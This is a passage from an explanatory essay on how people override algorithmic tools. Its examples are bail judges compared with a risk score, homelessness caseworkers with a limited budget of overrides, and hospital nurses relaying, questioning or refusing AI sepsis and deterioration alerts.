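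Comparing judges is a way around this problem. The court's rota assigns judges more or less at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place, so over many cases each judge sees a similar mix of people. Some judges release about 70 percent of defendants and others more than 95 percent. The outcomes of defendants seen by the most lenient judges therefore show how almost everyone behaves when released. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, among the people that judge released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent, which implied that 14.7 percent of defendants would have committed misconduct if the court had released everybody.

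They then repeated the exercise for defendants at or below each risk score. This gave them the misconduct rate the court would have seen had it released exactly the people the tool ranked as safest, for any number of releases. Each judge could then face a fair comparison:

*effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate*

Both rates are among released defendants, and a positive result means the judge did worse. The comparison holds the release rate fixed because a strict judge will see little misconduct simply by jailing a lot of people. If a judge releases 80 percent of defendants, her choices are compared with releasing the 80 percent who scored lowest. Any difference then comes from which defendants she released.

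### Most judges did worse, and a few did better

On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool. About 69 percent did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although the margin of error on that figure is wide. The people judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9 percent, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if everyone had been released, which implies that the people they jailed would have had a lower rate on average than the people they released.

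The effect of following every recommendation is easy to approximate in this court because the tool recommended release in about 84 percent of cases and judges released 83 percent. If the judges had always followed the tool, the estimated misconduct rate would have been 13.8 percent, lower than under their actual decisions.

The estimates depend on extending a line beyond most of the data, but the result barely changes when the researchers extend it only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and calculate best and worst cases for the remaining defendants. Even in the worst case for the tool, where all of those defendants would have offended, 87 percent of judges did worse than the tool. The pattern also held for each type of misconduct separately, so it doesn't seem to depend on judges caring more about serious crime than about missed hearings.

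The other 10 percent of judges, perhaps six people, beat the tool. They also tended to treat white and non-white defendants of equal risk more alike. Their success was not just luck, since judges who did well relative to the tool in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too. But when the researchers tested the judges against a more sophisticated machine-learning model, the estimated share who did worse rose to 95 percent, so fewer people may be able to beat these tools as they improve.

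Overrides can be harmful on average even when some people's overrides are valuable. Suppose ten caseworkers in the housing office each override 100 of the fraud tool's outputs. Nine are right 45 times each, and the tenth is right 80 times.

| | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Wrong decisions avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine caseworkers | 900 | 405 | 495 | −90 |
| The tenth | 100 | 80 | 20 | +60 |
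| Whole office | 1,000 | 485 | 515 | −30 |

A manager who looks only at the bottom row would ban overrides and avoid 30 wrong decisions. If she could let only the tenth caseworker override, she would avoid 90, but it is hard to identify that caseworker. Suppose she checks 20 overrides by each person and trusts anyone who got at least 12 right. The tenth caseworker will almost certainly pass, but there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one of the other nine will pass by luck. In most offices she could not check even 20, because once a claim is suspended, as when a defendant is jailed, she can seldom find out what would have happened otherwise.

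### What the better judges did differently

The researchers' data were also too noisy to identify the best judges with confidence, so they separated the judges who were very likely worse than the tool from all the rest, whom they called high-skill. The comparisons below are between these two groups. The high-skill group is probably larger than the 10 percent of judges who beat the tool.

Judges' experience, gender, race and party did not clearly predict which group they belonged to, nor did having a law degree or having been a prosecutor. But former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The researchers thought this might reflect a habit of deciding fast, though they did not claim to have explained it.

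The better judges overrode the tool as often as the others did, and at the same points on the risk scale. Both groups also used the facts available to the tool in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues tested this by building a model of each group that predicted, from those facts alone, whom its judges would release. The two models performed almost identically. The better judges outperformed their model and the other judges did worse than theirs, so the difference between the groups seems to lie in how they handled information the tool did not have.

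The judges had some of that information on the page in front of them. The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither detail was much help in predicting risk. They were more willing to release people whose file noted an aggravating factor, though that did help predict risk. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the better ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

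High-skill judges were also about 10 percentage points less likely to require money bail, and were more likely to order supervision or conditions dealing with drugs and alcohol. If treatment or supervision helps people turn up to court, some of these judges' success came from changing what defendants did after release rather than from predicting it better.

The weaker and better judges differed most clearly in how they reacted after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while out awaiting trial. Another judge had usually released that person, and the case was almost no guide to the risk posed by the next defendant. Yet the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the following four shifts, while the better judges hardly reacted. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the weaker judges' rate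 down about 12 points by the second shift. Across all the judges, the drop was concentrated among non-white defendants, and the extra detentions fell mostly on people the tool rated low-risk. Misconduct among the people released did not noticeably decrease.

### A third result from Wisconsin

The results of a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, don't fully agree with either study. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases in which a judge chose between release on a signature and cash bail. The judge saw the output of a risk tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in randomly selected cases.

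Random assignment solves part of the missing-outcomes problem. Both sets of cases should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. If the judge releases more of those people in one set, fewer of them in that set must have faced needless cash bail. Researchers can therefore compare error rates with and without the tool, even though nobody can observe either rate in full.

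The judge agreed with the tool about 6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but made mistakes at the same rate. The tool on its own did worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for people who did not need it. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge.

These are interim results, which the researchers offer chiefly to illustrate their method, and according to *Better Together?* the trial evaluated only one judge. The mid-Atlantic study also held the number of releases fixed, while the Wisconsin study took the tool's recommendations as they stood. Those recommendations tended to be harsher than the judge's decisions, so some of the judge's advantage may have come from leniency rather than skill in telling defendants apart. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every bail judge would do better by following the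 tool's recommendations.

### Why the two main studies disagree

The Colorado trial and the mid-Atlantic bail study conflict less than they first appear to, because the trial compared staff with and without a score, while the bail study compared judges who had a score with the score alone. Bail judges might well have done worse without the tool, and the Colorado estimate of how the tool would have performed alone is too imprecise to rule out a small advantage for either the staff or the tool. Still, the Colorado staff seem to have at least matched their tool, whereas the judges did much worse than theirs. The explanations for this difference are inferences, because no one has tested teams like Colorado's in the bail court or lone workers in Colorado's agency.

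Part of the difference lies in what counted as a good outcome. By law, bail judges had one goal in deciding whom to release, avoiding misconduct, and their tool predicted misconduct, so they could beat it only by predicting better. The Colorado tool predicted foster care, but the researchers judged decisions by hospital visits, and the staff also had to consider whether an investigation would do any good. A child with a high score and an open case may gain little from a new investigation. A worker who chooses a child with a lower score instead may still agree with the tool's estimate of the risk.

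The bail measure is also incomplete because it treats all detentions as equally harmful. A judge gets no credit for releasing a defendant who would lose his job in jail instead of a slightly safer one who has no job to lose. Judges are not supposed to weigh such things, but some may. However, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the tool within every group the researchers examined, by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, and hidden sympathy for one of those groups would not produce that pattern.

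Colorado staff also had better private information, meaning what the worker knows and the tool does not, than the bail judges did. It included the allegation itself, the most important fact in the case. The agency had deliberately limited the tool's inputs, and staff knew what was missing. The bail tool already used the type of charge and the criminal record. Judges had other details, but many were of little use, and most judges used them badly. Extra information helps only if it bears on the outcome and the person knows how much weight to give it.

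Whether a tool gives a recommendation or only a number may also matter. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges have some protection from blame if they follow the tool's advice to release someone and the release goes wrong, but are exposed if they released the person against its advice. Colorado's workers received a number without a recommendation, so disagreeing with it carried less of that risk.

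Colorado's workers also made their decisions in groups. A bail judge who had just heard about a violent crime could jail the next defendant without explaining herself to anyone, while a Colorado worker in the same mood had to persuade about four colleagues, at least one of them a supervisor. In a discussion, colleagues can ask why a missing phone number matters or mention something one person overlooked. Discussion should also reduce the influence of any one poor decision-maker, though it could reduce the influence of an excellent one too. The trial reports results only for teams, so Colorado's workers may have varied in skill as much as the judges did.

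There is little direct evidence that teams help. Most Colorado teams had four to six members, and larger ones seemed to reduce some disparities between groups of children more. But the researchers detected no difference in overall harm, and they had not assigned team sizes at random. A team is also not always necessary. In Allegheny, only a screener and a supervisor handled most referrals, and staff still worked around faulty scores.

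Finally, staff in the two workplaces had very different amounts of time. Bail judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing took less than five minutes by video link, usually with no prosecutor present and only a few routine words from the public defender. Colorado's teams spent an average of about 20 minutes on a decision, although most decisions took less than 15. With five people in the room, the average comes to about 100 minutes of staff time per report, and about two-thirds of the reports ended with no investigation.

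## Homelessness caseworkers and the limited supply of overrides

Even a correct override takes time, and the time a Colorado team spent on one family was not available for the next. A worker who has time for only a few overrides must choose which errors to correct, so she will knowingly let some through.

In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel and colleagues model this choice mathematically. A worker has K overrides to use over T periods, and a default rule decides every other case. Their example is a caseworker who places homeless households. If the default sends a family to emergency shelter, which is a bed for the night, she can override it and place the family in transitional housing, which lasts longer and comes with support but is much scarcer.

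### Why overrides run out

The number of overrides can be limited even if nobody sets a quota. Housing slots are the firmest limit, since a caseworker cannot place more families in transitional housing than there are vacancies. Managers' scrutiny is a softer limit, because a worker who departs from the rule every day will eventually have to explain herself. She also needs time to find out whether the default is wrong, and time is scarce in most of the offices Lipsky described.

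Some overrides save resources instead. When Allegheny's staff screen out a referral that the tool flagged, an investigator has one visit fewer to make.

### When to use one

In the model, two households arrive in each period and only one place is available. By default, it goes to the needier household. The caseworker can see how much each household would benefit, and the gain from an override is how much more the less needy one would benefit. If that household would benefit less, the gain is zero and the default is right. When need is unrelated to benefit, the default is right half the time.

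In this model, a default is therefore "wrong" when it produces less total benefit, which is a narrower idea than a malfunctioning tool. It reflects a real conflict in homelessness services, where the rules put the most vulnerable first but funders often judge agencies by how many households stay housed.

Let V(τ, k) be the highest total benefit the caseworker can expect with τ periods left, counting the present one, and k overrides in hand. If she follows the default now, she can expect V(τ−1, k) from the remaining periods. If she overrides, she collects the gain but can expect only V(τ−1, k−1) afterwards. She should override when

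*gain ≥ V(τ−1, k) − V(τ−1, k−1)*

The right-hand side is the value of keeping the override for later. To calculate it, one starts from the last period and works backwards with

*V(τ, k) = m + p × V(τ−1, k) + (1 − p) × E[max{V(τ−1, k), gain + V(τ−1, k−1)}]*

Here m is the average benefit of following the default for one period, p is the chance that the default is right, and E is the average over the gains that occur when it is wrong. V is zero after the last period, so saving an override then has no value and she should use it for any gain. The same is true earlier if she has an override for every remaining period.

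### Two periods and one override

The smallest case with a real choice has two periods and one override. Suppose the default is right half the time. When it is wrong, the gains from overriding it follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, so larger gains are rarer.

In the second period, the caseworker will use a saved override if the default is wrong. The default is wrong half the time, and overriding it then gains 10 on average, so saving the override is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. In the first period she should therefore override only if the default is wrong and the gain is at least 5. The chance of both is 0.5 × e^(−0.5), or about 30 percent. In roughly another 20 percent of first periods, she sees that the default is wrong but follows it because the gain is too small.

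The same numbers give an obedience comparison for several ways of using the override:

| What the caseworker does | Average gain over always following the default |
|---|---|
| Keeps the override for the second period | 5.0 |
| Uses it on the first error she sees | 7.5 |
| In the first period, overrides only for a gain of at least 5 | 8.0 |
| Knows both gains in advance and picks the larger | 8.8 |
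| Has an override for each period | 10.0 |

Timing the override well adds only 0.5 compared with simply correcting the first error. A second override would add another 2.0, so in this case the shortage of overrides does more harm than bad timing.

If every gain doubles, the threshold doubles to 10. The chance of an override in the first period is then 0.5 × e^(−10/20), which is still about 30 percent.

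### Why rare, very large gains reward waiting

Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for any number of periods and overrides, multiplying every household's possible improvement by the same factor doesn't change the best worker's chance of overriding at any given point. The factor multiplies both the present gain and the value of every later opportunity, so it cancels when she compares them. Adding the same amount to every improvement has no effect either, because the gain is the difference between two households' improvements. So an office where errors endanger lives need not have a higher override rate than one where they cause minor inconvenience.

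The shape of the distribution does matter, especially how much of the total benefit comes from a few extreme cases. Suppose that in the two-period example, nine in ten gains are 1 and the rest are 91. The mean is still 10 and the threshold is still 5, but now only the gains of 91 exceed it. The chance of an override in the first period falls from 30 percent to 5 percent, and the caseworker knowingly leaves nine in ten of the errors she sees in that period uncorrected.

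The researchers' simulations show the same effect with smoother distributions. For two distributions with the same average gain of 1, the threshold for overriding was 0.37 when extreme gains were rarer and 0.58 when they were more common. A worker would therefore override for a gain of 0.5 only in the first setting. With 20 periods and five overrides, workers facing very uneven gains saved most of their overrides for the final periods, while those facing more uniform gains used them at a nearly constant rate.

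A careful worker can therefore have a low override rate because she is saving her overrides for an emergency. But the model assumes that she knows how much each override would gain and never overrides a correct default. Most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges fell far short of this, and allowing people like them fewer overrides might well do less harm than allowing them many.

### Placements in St. Louis

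To see whether real caseworkers behave this way, the researchers used 2008 to 2014 records from St. Louis's homelessness services. Caseworkers had no scoring tool to override in those years, so the researchers reconstructed a default by fitting short decision trees to the caseworkers' past decisions. Each tree predicts a placement from at most four questions about facts such as age, income and earlier calls to the hotline. The researchers counted a placement as an override if it differed from the prediction.

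The method comes from *Discretionary Trees* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2023), which examined which households received exceptions. Of 12,546 placements, 3,065 departed from the trees' predictions. Caseworkers moved 688 households up from shelter to transitional housing and 749 down from transitional housing to shelter, and both groups were mostly less vulnerable households. Judging by a statistical model of who would become homeless again within two years, the households they moved up stood to gain more from transitional housing than randomly chosen households with the same predicted placement. Those they moved down did not stand to lose noticeably more than random households. The caseworkers did not have these predictions. Still, someone who thinks the most vulnerable should come first might not regard these overrides as corrections.

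The 2026 study asked when caseworkers made exceptions. It used the number of households that had left each service in the previous seven days as a measure of new openings. The table shows how the odds of an override changed with a typical rise in departures (one standard deviation):

| | 5.7 more departures from shelter | 4.4 more departures from transitional housing |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of moving a household up | 16% lower | 10% higher |
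| Odds of moving a household down | 16% higher | 19% lower |

Overrides thus moved towards whichever service had openings, as expected if an opening makes an override easier to make. The 10 percent figure could be due to chance. When the researchers instead counted departures over the previous calendar week, the results for moving households down were in the same direction but could also be due to chance.

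The odds of an override were also 24 percent higher on Mondays, and 24 percent lower at weekends, than from Tuesday to Friday. They were highest in October, the first month of the federal fiscal year, although only November, December (41 percent lower) and June were clearly below it.

### Other explanations for the Monday and October peaks

In the model, using overrides early is best when gains are fairly uniform and there is little reason to wait. But Pokharel and colleagues call their calendar results descriptive, because staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern. With fewer staff at weekends, harder decisions may wait until Monday. Families who have waited all weekend may also arrive in worse shape than typical weekday cases, so Monday may bring more cases that the usual rule does not fit. Something similar could happen in October, when budgets and reporting cycles restart.

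The calendar pattern also came mostly from moving households down to shelter. For moves up, neither Monday nor any month stood out clearly in the main analysis. In the model, a move up uses some of the budget and a move down saves it, so these peaks are weak evidence that caseworkers were using up their budget early. The researchers also found no sign that the link between spare capacity and overrides grew stronger as the fiscal year went on. *Budgets as Dynamic Gatekeepers*, which models fixed budgets using the example of doctors who control medical spending, describes the opposite incentive, to use up what is left towards the end of the year.

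The reconstructed default is another weakness. Some counted overrides may be errors by the decision tree, or cases where caseworkers followed a routine too complicated for four questions to capture. The share of placements counted as overrides fell from 23 percent with two-question trees to 20 percent with six-question trees. The capacity and calendar results hardly changed, which is reassuring, but there is no independent record of the caseworkers' usual practice to check the trees against.

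### After the scores arrived

Federal policy later required communities to prioritise households by vulnerability scores, which gave St. Louis a formal default. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested how well the scores predicted who received intensive housing help there between 2021 and 2024. Among single adults, the main score ranked a person who received this help above one who did not about 69 percent of the time. The figures for families and young people were 53 and 51 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers say many factors influence who gets housed, especially whether suitable housing was available when staff assessed the household. It is therefore impossible to tell from these figures whether caseworkers disagreed with a score or had no housing to offer.

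The same study had two small language models rank the households by vulnerability, twice each. The correlation between a model's two rankings was between 0.03 and 0.48, where 1 would mean an identical order. Larger models may be more consistent, but this is worth checking before an agency adopts one. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing whether rankings change between runs and whether a model contradicts itself within a run, for instance by placing A above B, B above C and C above A. In the paper's tests, the model that contradicted itself least did not have the most stable rankings.

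An unreliable default is especially harmful when overrides are scarce. In the two-period example, if the default is wrong one time in ten, the threshold in the first period is only 1, and the caseworker corrects about 91 percent of the errors over the two periods. If it is wrong half the time, she corrects 65 percent, and if it is wrong four times in five, 54 percent. Her skill is the same in each case. She corrects more errors on average when the default is worse, but the number of errors grows faster. An agency that relies on staff to make up for a poor tool may therefore find that they correct a smaller share of its errors when their corrections are most needed.

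### When correction depends on capacity

If overrides depend on capacity, two families with the same wrong output can be treated differently because one arrived in a week when a place came free. Some of this is unavoidable when places are scarce, because a caseworker cannot give a family housing that does not exist. Unequal treatment is harder to defend when a correction takes only staff time. Whether the tenant with the false fraud flag gets the phone call she needs should not depend on the day the tool flags her.

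Variation of this kind also makes override rates hard to interpret. Suppose a city's caseworkers override 20 percent of a housing tool's recommendations in October and 12 percent in December. The tool may have improved, or transitional housing may have filled up, leaving staff to accept recommendations they think are wrong. A trial in October would overestimate how many errors staff correct in December. An obedience comparison should therefore cover busy and quiet periods and count the errors that staff noticed but lacked the resources to correct. Override logs omit these errors because the worker followed the tool.

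## Nurses who carry, question and refuse AI alerts

A homelessness caseworker with a vacant place to offer can override the default herself, but a hospital nurse often cannot, because a doctor decides on the treatment. When an AI tool flags a patient, the nurse can pass the warning on, question it or refuse to act on it. Each of these takes time and judgment that the hospital may not have planned for.

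At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, nurses passed on warnings from Sepsis Watch, a tool that predicts sepsis. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can cause organ failure and death, and doctors can treat sepsis if they catch it early. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2020), who belonged to the team that built and studied the tool, report in *The Human Body is a Black Box* that about one in five patients admitted to the hospital developed sepsis, and about one in ten of those died there.

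### A phone call between the model and the doctor

Duke had tried automatic warnings before. For some high-risk patients, a pop-up appeared in the electronic health record more than 100 times a day, and staff cancelled 86 percent of the notifications. Clinicians call this alert fatigue. After enough false or useless warnings, people start to ignore all of them, including the few that matter.

When Sepsis Watch went live in November 2018, its designers put a nurse between the model and the doctor. Every hour, the model estimates how likely each patient in the emergency department is to develop sepsis within four hours. An iPad app shows each patient as a coloured card: yellow for low risk, orange for medium, red for a score above 60 percent, and black for patients who already meet the hospital's criteria for sepsis. A rapid response nurse, who usually helps care for patients who may be getting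 worse, watches the cards from another part of the hospital.

The nurse may not diagnose or treat sepsis herself. For every red or black card, she phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. If the doctor agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, she follows the case until staff have completed the recommended steps. If the doctor disagrees, she moves the card to a list of screened patients.

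Only about one in five patients with a red card, which marked scores above the 60 percent threshold, had sepsis, so nurses had to make about five calls to find one case. If doctors had treated every red card as a diagnosis, about four in five of those patients would have received unnecessary treatment. The procedure guarded against this through formal oversight, by leaving the diagnosis to the doctor. The designers had planned much less for what nurses would have to do to get doctors to listen.

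*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) reports interviews with eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors in early 2019. The two groups had rarely worked together, and the calls reversed the usual chain of command. *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023) quotes a nurse whose first reaction to the plan was "Are you kidding me?"

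The nurses worked out their own ways of making the calls welcome. They grouped patients from the same area of the department into one call and avoided phoning just before a shift change. Some began by asking whether it was a good time, while others mentioned a detail from the patient's record to show that they had done some work before calling. Hao reports that they settled on one call a day covering several patients, though this can hardly have applied to urgent cases.

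Reading the record before calling was also the nurses' idea. Sendak and colleagues write that the design team had not specified this step, and that nurses adopted it to be able to answer doctors' questions. Sandhu describes the chart review as an official part of the procedure, so this informal oversight had apparently become part of the job.

Nurses found it hardest to explain why the model had flagged someone who didn't look septic. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses, recalls, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." The designers had not tried to make the model explain its scores, partly because experts disagree about what counts as sepsis. They gave clinicians a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, similar to a drug label, which covered the model's accuracy and proper uses but could not explain an individual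 score. So nurses used the patient's record to make the case. They might point out that the patient had come in with a cough and was already on antibiotics, and ask whether the doctor was thinking of sepsis. This reasoning was the nurse's own and may have had little to do with the pattern the model had found.

Some doctors had good reasons for their doubts. They told Sandhu that the model missed patients who went on to intensive care and flagged others who turned out to have lung disease. One doctor could predict the calls, which came about an hour after the doctor ordered blood cultures to test for infection. The model was apparently responding to the order, which reflected the doctor's own suspicion, so the doctor learned nothing from the call. At first, some doctors also worried that a patient could sue them if they dismissed a warning that proved right.

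The nurses saw a screen rather than the patient, so they could catch only errors that showed up in the record. One nurse told Sandhu that she did not argue with doctors who weren't worried about sepsis, because they were the ones who knew the patient. Nurses also sometimes waited for more test results before they felt confident enough to call. Sepsis at Duke set in about two hours after admission on average, so waiting an hour could use up much of the warning time.

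After the interviews, the hospital changed the procedure so that nurses no longer had to phone if a doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment. Sandhu's findings may be somewhat favourable to the tool, since four of the 15 people interviewed had helped develop it and several of the paper's authors are named as its inventors.

### What repair work cost the nurses

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the same project for Data & Society, a research institute. The fieldwork at Duke included 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. They argue that a new technology breaks things even when it works as intended. Sepsis Watch disrupted the hospital's chain of command, the way information reached doctors, and expectations about who could raise a diagnosis with whom.

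Repair work is what staff do to mend such breaks so that the tool can function in a particular place. It does not have to restore the old arrangement. *Sepsis Watch in Practice* (McNealy, 2020) quotes an article from the institute in which repair is "not about recovering a status quo". At Duke, nurses kept phoning doctors about diagnoses, and over time both groups got used to it.

Data & Society reports that the nurses drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules, their clinical expertise and their sense of a doctor's mood, among other things. Head nurses also held pizza parties to build their colleagues' trust in the tool. Much of this was emotional labour, the work of managing one's own and other people's feelings to get a job done. A nurse who phones a busy doctor about a false alarm has to put up with the doctor's irritation and then phone the same doctor about the next red card.

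Elish and Watkins found that the hospital setting tended to hide and undervalue this work. Royer (2020) adds in *Repairing Innovation*, a summary of their report, that the tool may have given doctors more time for their patients' sepsis risk while giving nurses more to do. But several nurses were proud of the new role, and one told Sandhu that she preferred it to turning and cleaning patients. Duke also recognised at least some of the work by creating a full-time post to support the clinicians who used the tool.

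It is unclear how much patients benefited. Hao reports that managers and clinicians believed sepsis deaths had fallen dramatically, but the evidence was anecdotal and the formal trial's results were not yet available. Elish and Watkins wondered whether the improvement came from the alerts or from nurses regularly reminding doctors about sepsis. One doctor in Sandhu's study had become much more conscious of sepsis and half expected the phone to ring, which supports the second explanation. If the reminders caused most of the improvement, a hospital that replaced the nurses with an automatic message to save money could lose the benefit even though it kept the model.

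### A refusal in Nevada

In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a nurse for 14 years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, describes a shift a few years ago when he was helping out in the emergency department. An ambulance had brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, followed protocol and told Hart to take the patient to a room, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

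Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were not working properly, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

This account comes from Hart, who believed the fluids could have caused a life-threatening complication. The hospital would not comment on the case, but a spokesperson said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its care teams.

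If the account is right, the woman's safety depended on five things that could easily have gone differently. Hart examined her before he started the drip, understood what the catheter meant, and was willing to defy the person running the shift. A doctor was close enough to hear them, and agreed with him. If each condition had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about one time in three. The 80 percent figure is invented, and Hart might have gone to find a doctor himself, but a safeguard that requires several uncertain conditions to hold is less reliable than any one of them.

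The alert may have been correct, since a dialysis patient with low blood pressure can have sepsis. If she did, the alert would have counted as a success in a test of the tool's accuracy. The danger came from a protocol that required fluids after the alert without allowing for her kidneys. A comparison of obedience to alerts therefore has to include what staff must do once an alert appears, as well as whether the alert is right.

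Refusals can also be silent. In a hypothetical example from Rossetti's *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (2026), a hospital patient is due insulin with a meal, but the meal is late. The nurse holds back the insulin, because without food it could push the patient's blood sugar too low, and gives the patient some crackers. Because the protocol calls for insulin and the record shows no dose, an AI agent that the hospital uses to shorten stays recommends the insulin to a junior doctor. The doctor gives it, and the patient's blood sugar falls to a critical level. Rossetti advises people who build such tools never to assume that missing data means missed care.

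Disagreements between nurses and software seem common. The union National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,000 nurses in 2024, and two-thirds said their own assessment had at some point differed from a computer's prediction. The survey cannot show who was right, and nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to answer it.

### What false alerts cost

Even a good tool produces mostly false alerts when the event it predicts is rare. In a hypothetical hospital, 20 of 1,000 patients are about to deteriorate. The tool flags 16 of them, along with 5 percent of the other 980, which is 49 patients. Nurses therefore receive 65 alerts, about a quarter of which are true. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, they spend almost 11 hours checking, or about 40 minutes for each true alert.

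That could be time well spent. But if the nurses had already noticed 12 of the 16 patients, the alerts would identify only four new ones in the same 11 hours, or one every two and three-quarter hours or so. The value of an alert depends on what the staff would have missed without it, which the tool's accuracy doesn't measure.

In 2023, UC Davis Health in California began piloting the BioButton, a small sensor worn on the chest, in its bone marrow transplant unit. The sensor continuously measured heart rate, temperature and breathing, and the system alerted nurses to changes. Nurses thought that it mostly found what they already knew. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there for 17 years and a union representative, told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and that she often followed them up without finding anything.

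Beebe also questioned one of the managers' reasons for using the BioButton, which was that it could help detect bleeding in the brain, a particular danger for patients on her unit. The early signs are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking up, and the device measured none of them. By the time a stroke showed in heart rate or breathing, she said, the patient would be close to death.

The hospital stopped using the device after about a year. According to Beebe, nurses noticed the sickest patients much faster than the device did. UC Davis Health said more mildly that the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitoring. Both explanations can be true. The hospital had run the device alongside its old monitors, so it could see what the alerts added before depending on them. That comparison required nurses to answer the extra alerts for about a year.

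Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that about half the alerts from its central monitoring team are false. If this one nurse's impression is accurate, the tool compares well with the earlier examples, such as Duke's, where nurses had to make about five calls for each true case. Mitchell's stronger complaint is that hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians, who keep the final decision, and that it tests the systems rigorously and monitors them continuously.

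Kaiser uses a tool called Advance Alert Monitor in 21 hospitals in Northern California and says it saves about 500 lives a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why nurses are protesting AI*. Nurses told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that the tool raised false alarms and missed some patients who were quickly getting worse. Both accounts could be true, since a tool can save hundreds of people and still miss others.

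As staff come to rely on a tool, missed patients may be a greater danger than false alerts. A nurse who answers a false alert loses ten minutes, but one who assumes that no alert means the patient is well may not check on the patient at all. Researchers who study automation bias describe this as an error of omission. Alert fatigue can lead to the same result when an alert appears but nobody reads it.

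False alerts were a problem long before the current tools. Duke's earlier pop-ups seem to have come from the National Early Warning Score, which uses fixed rules to add up points for vital signs. The nurses Sandhu interviewed overwhelmingly preferred Sepsis Watch to it. A newer model can therefore reduce the burden of alerts, particularly if it replaces an old system instead of being added on top.

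### Pressure on nurses' time and judgment

Nurses need time to question a tool, and some employers use other software to measure how they spend their time. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026), seven current and former nurses on Kaiser's telephone advice lines said that managers routinely criticised nurses whose calls lasted more than 15 minutes, and that call length affected their monthly performance scores. They had once had about ten minutes between calls to write notes or recover from a hard conversation, but later had 30 seconds or less when the lines were busy.

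Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, an advice nurse and union steward, spent more than an hour on the phone with a suicidal man because she had to wait for the police to reach him. She knew the call would raise her average call time for weeks. A 60-minute call is 45 minutes over a 15-minute target, so a nurse whose other calls average fourteen and a half minutes needs 90 of them to bring the average back to the target. A target like this works much like the limited supply of overrides in Pokharel and colleagues' model, because each long call leaves a nurse less room for another.

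Pa Vue, another advice nurse and union representative, described a more direct penalty. She had seen nurses get lower scores for going against the software's recommendation based on their professional opinion, or for booking an appointment without consulting a doctor. Her own score once fell because she had repeated advice to a patient who she feared had a heart problem. If managers do mark nurses down in this way, they are discouraging the disagreement that makes human oversight useful.

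Kaiser denies part of this. It told The Markup that it does not use average call time to assess performance or enforce limits on call length, and that people review whatever its monitoring tools produce. It would not discuss its internal systems in detail. Both accounts could be true, for instance if individual managers bring up call times in meetings but the official assessment leaves them out.

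There is no direct evidence that shorter calls have harmed patients. A 2024 records request found no complaints to the state regulator about Kaiser's call times. But patients may not know what a longer call would have included, and the nurses never learn what happens after they hang up. The nurses' union was also about to negotiate a contract in which AI was likely to be an issue, so both sides had reason to put their case strongly.

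In the summer of 2024, Kaiser also began testing an AI tool that rated nurses' empathy and tone of voice. Because the tool was judging the nurses themselves, they could not override its ratings. One nurse said it "would grade us wrong all the time". Nurses organised a petition, and the test ended that November, although managers told union representatives it might return.

Scheduling software can affect checking even earlier, by determining who is on the ward. *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) reports that nurses at HCA, a large American hospital company, say a scheduling tool called Timpani ignores their shift preferences. They have also raised concerns about staffing at several sites. These are allegations, and poor staffing can have many causes. But if a ward's safety depends on a nurse who recognises a dialysis catheter and will argue about it,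 a schedule made as if nurses were interchangeable can remove that safeguard without anyone deciding to.

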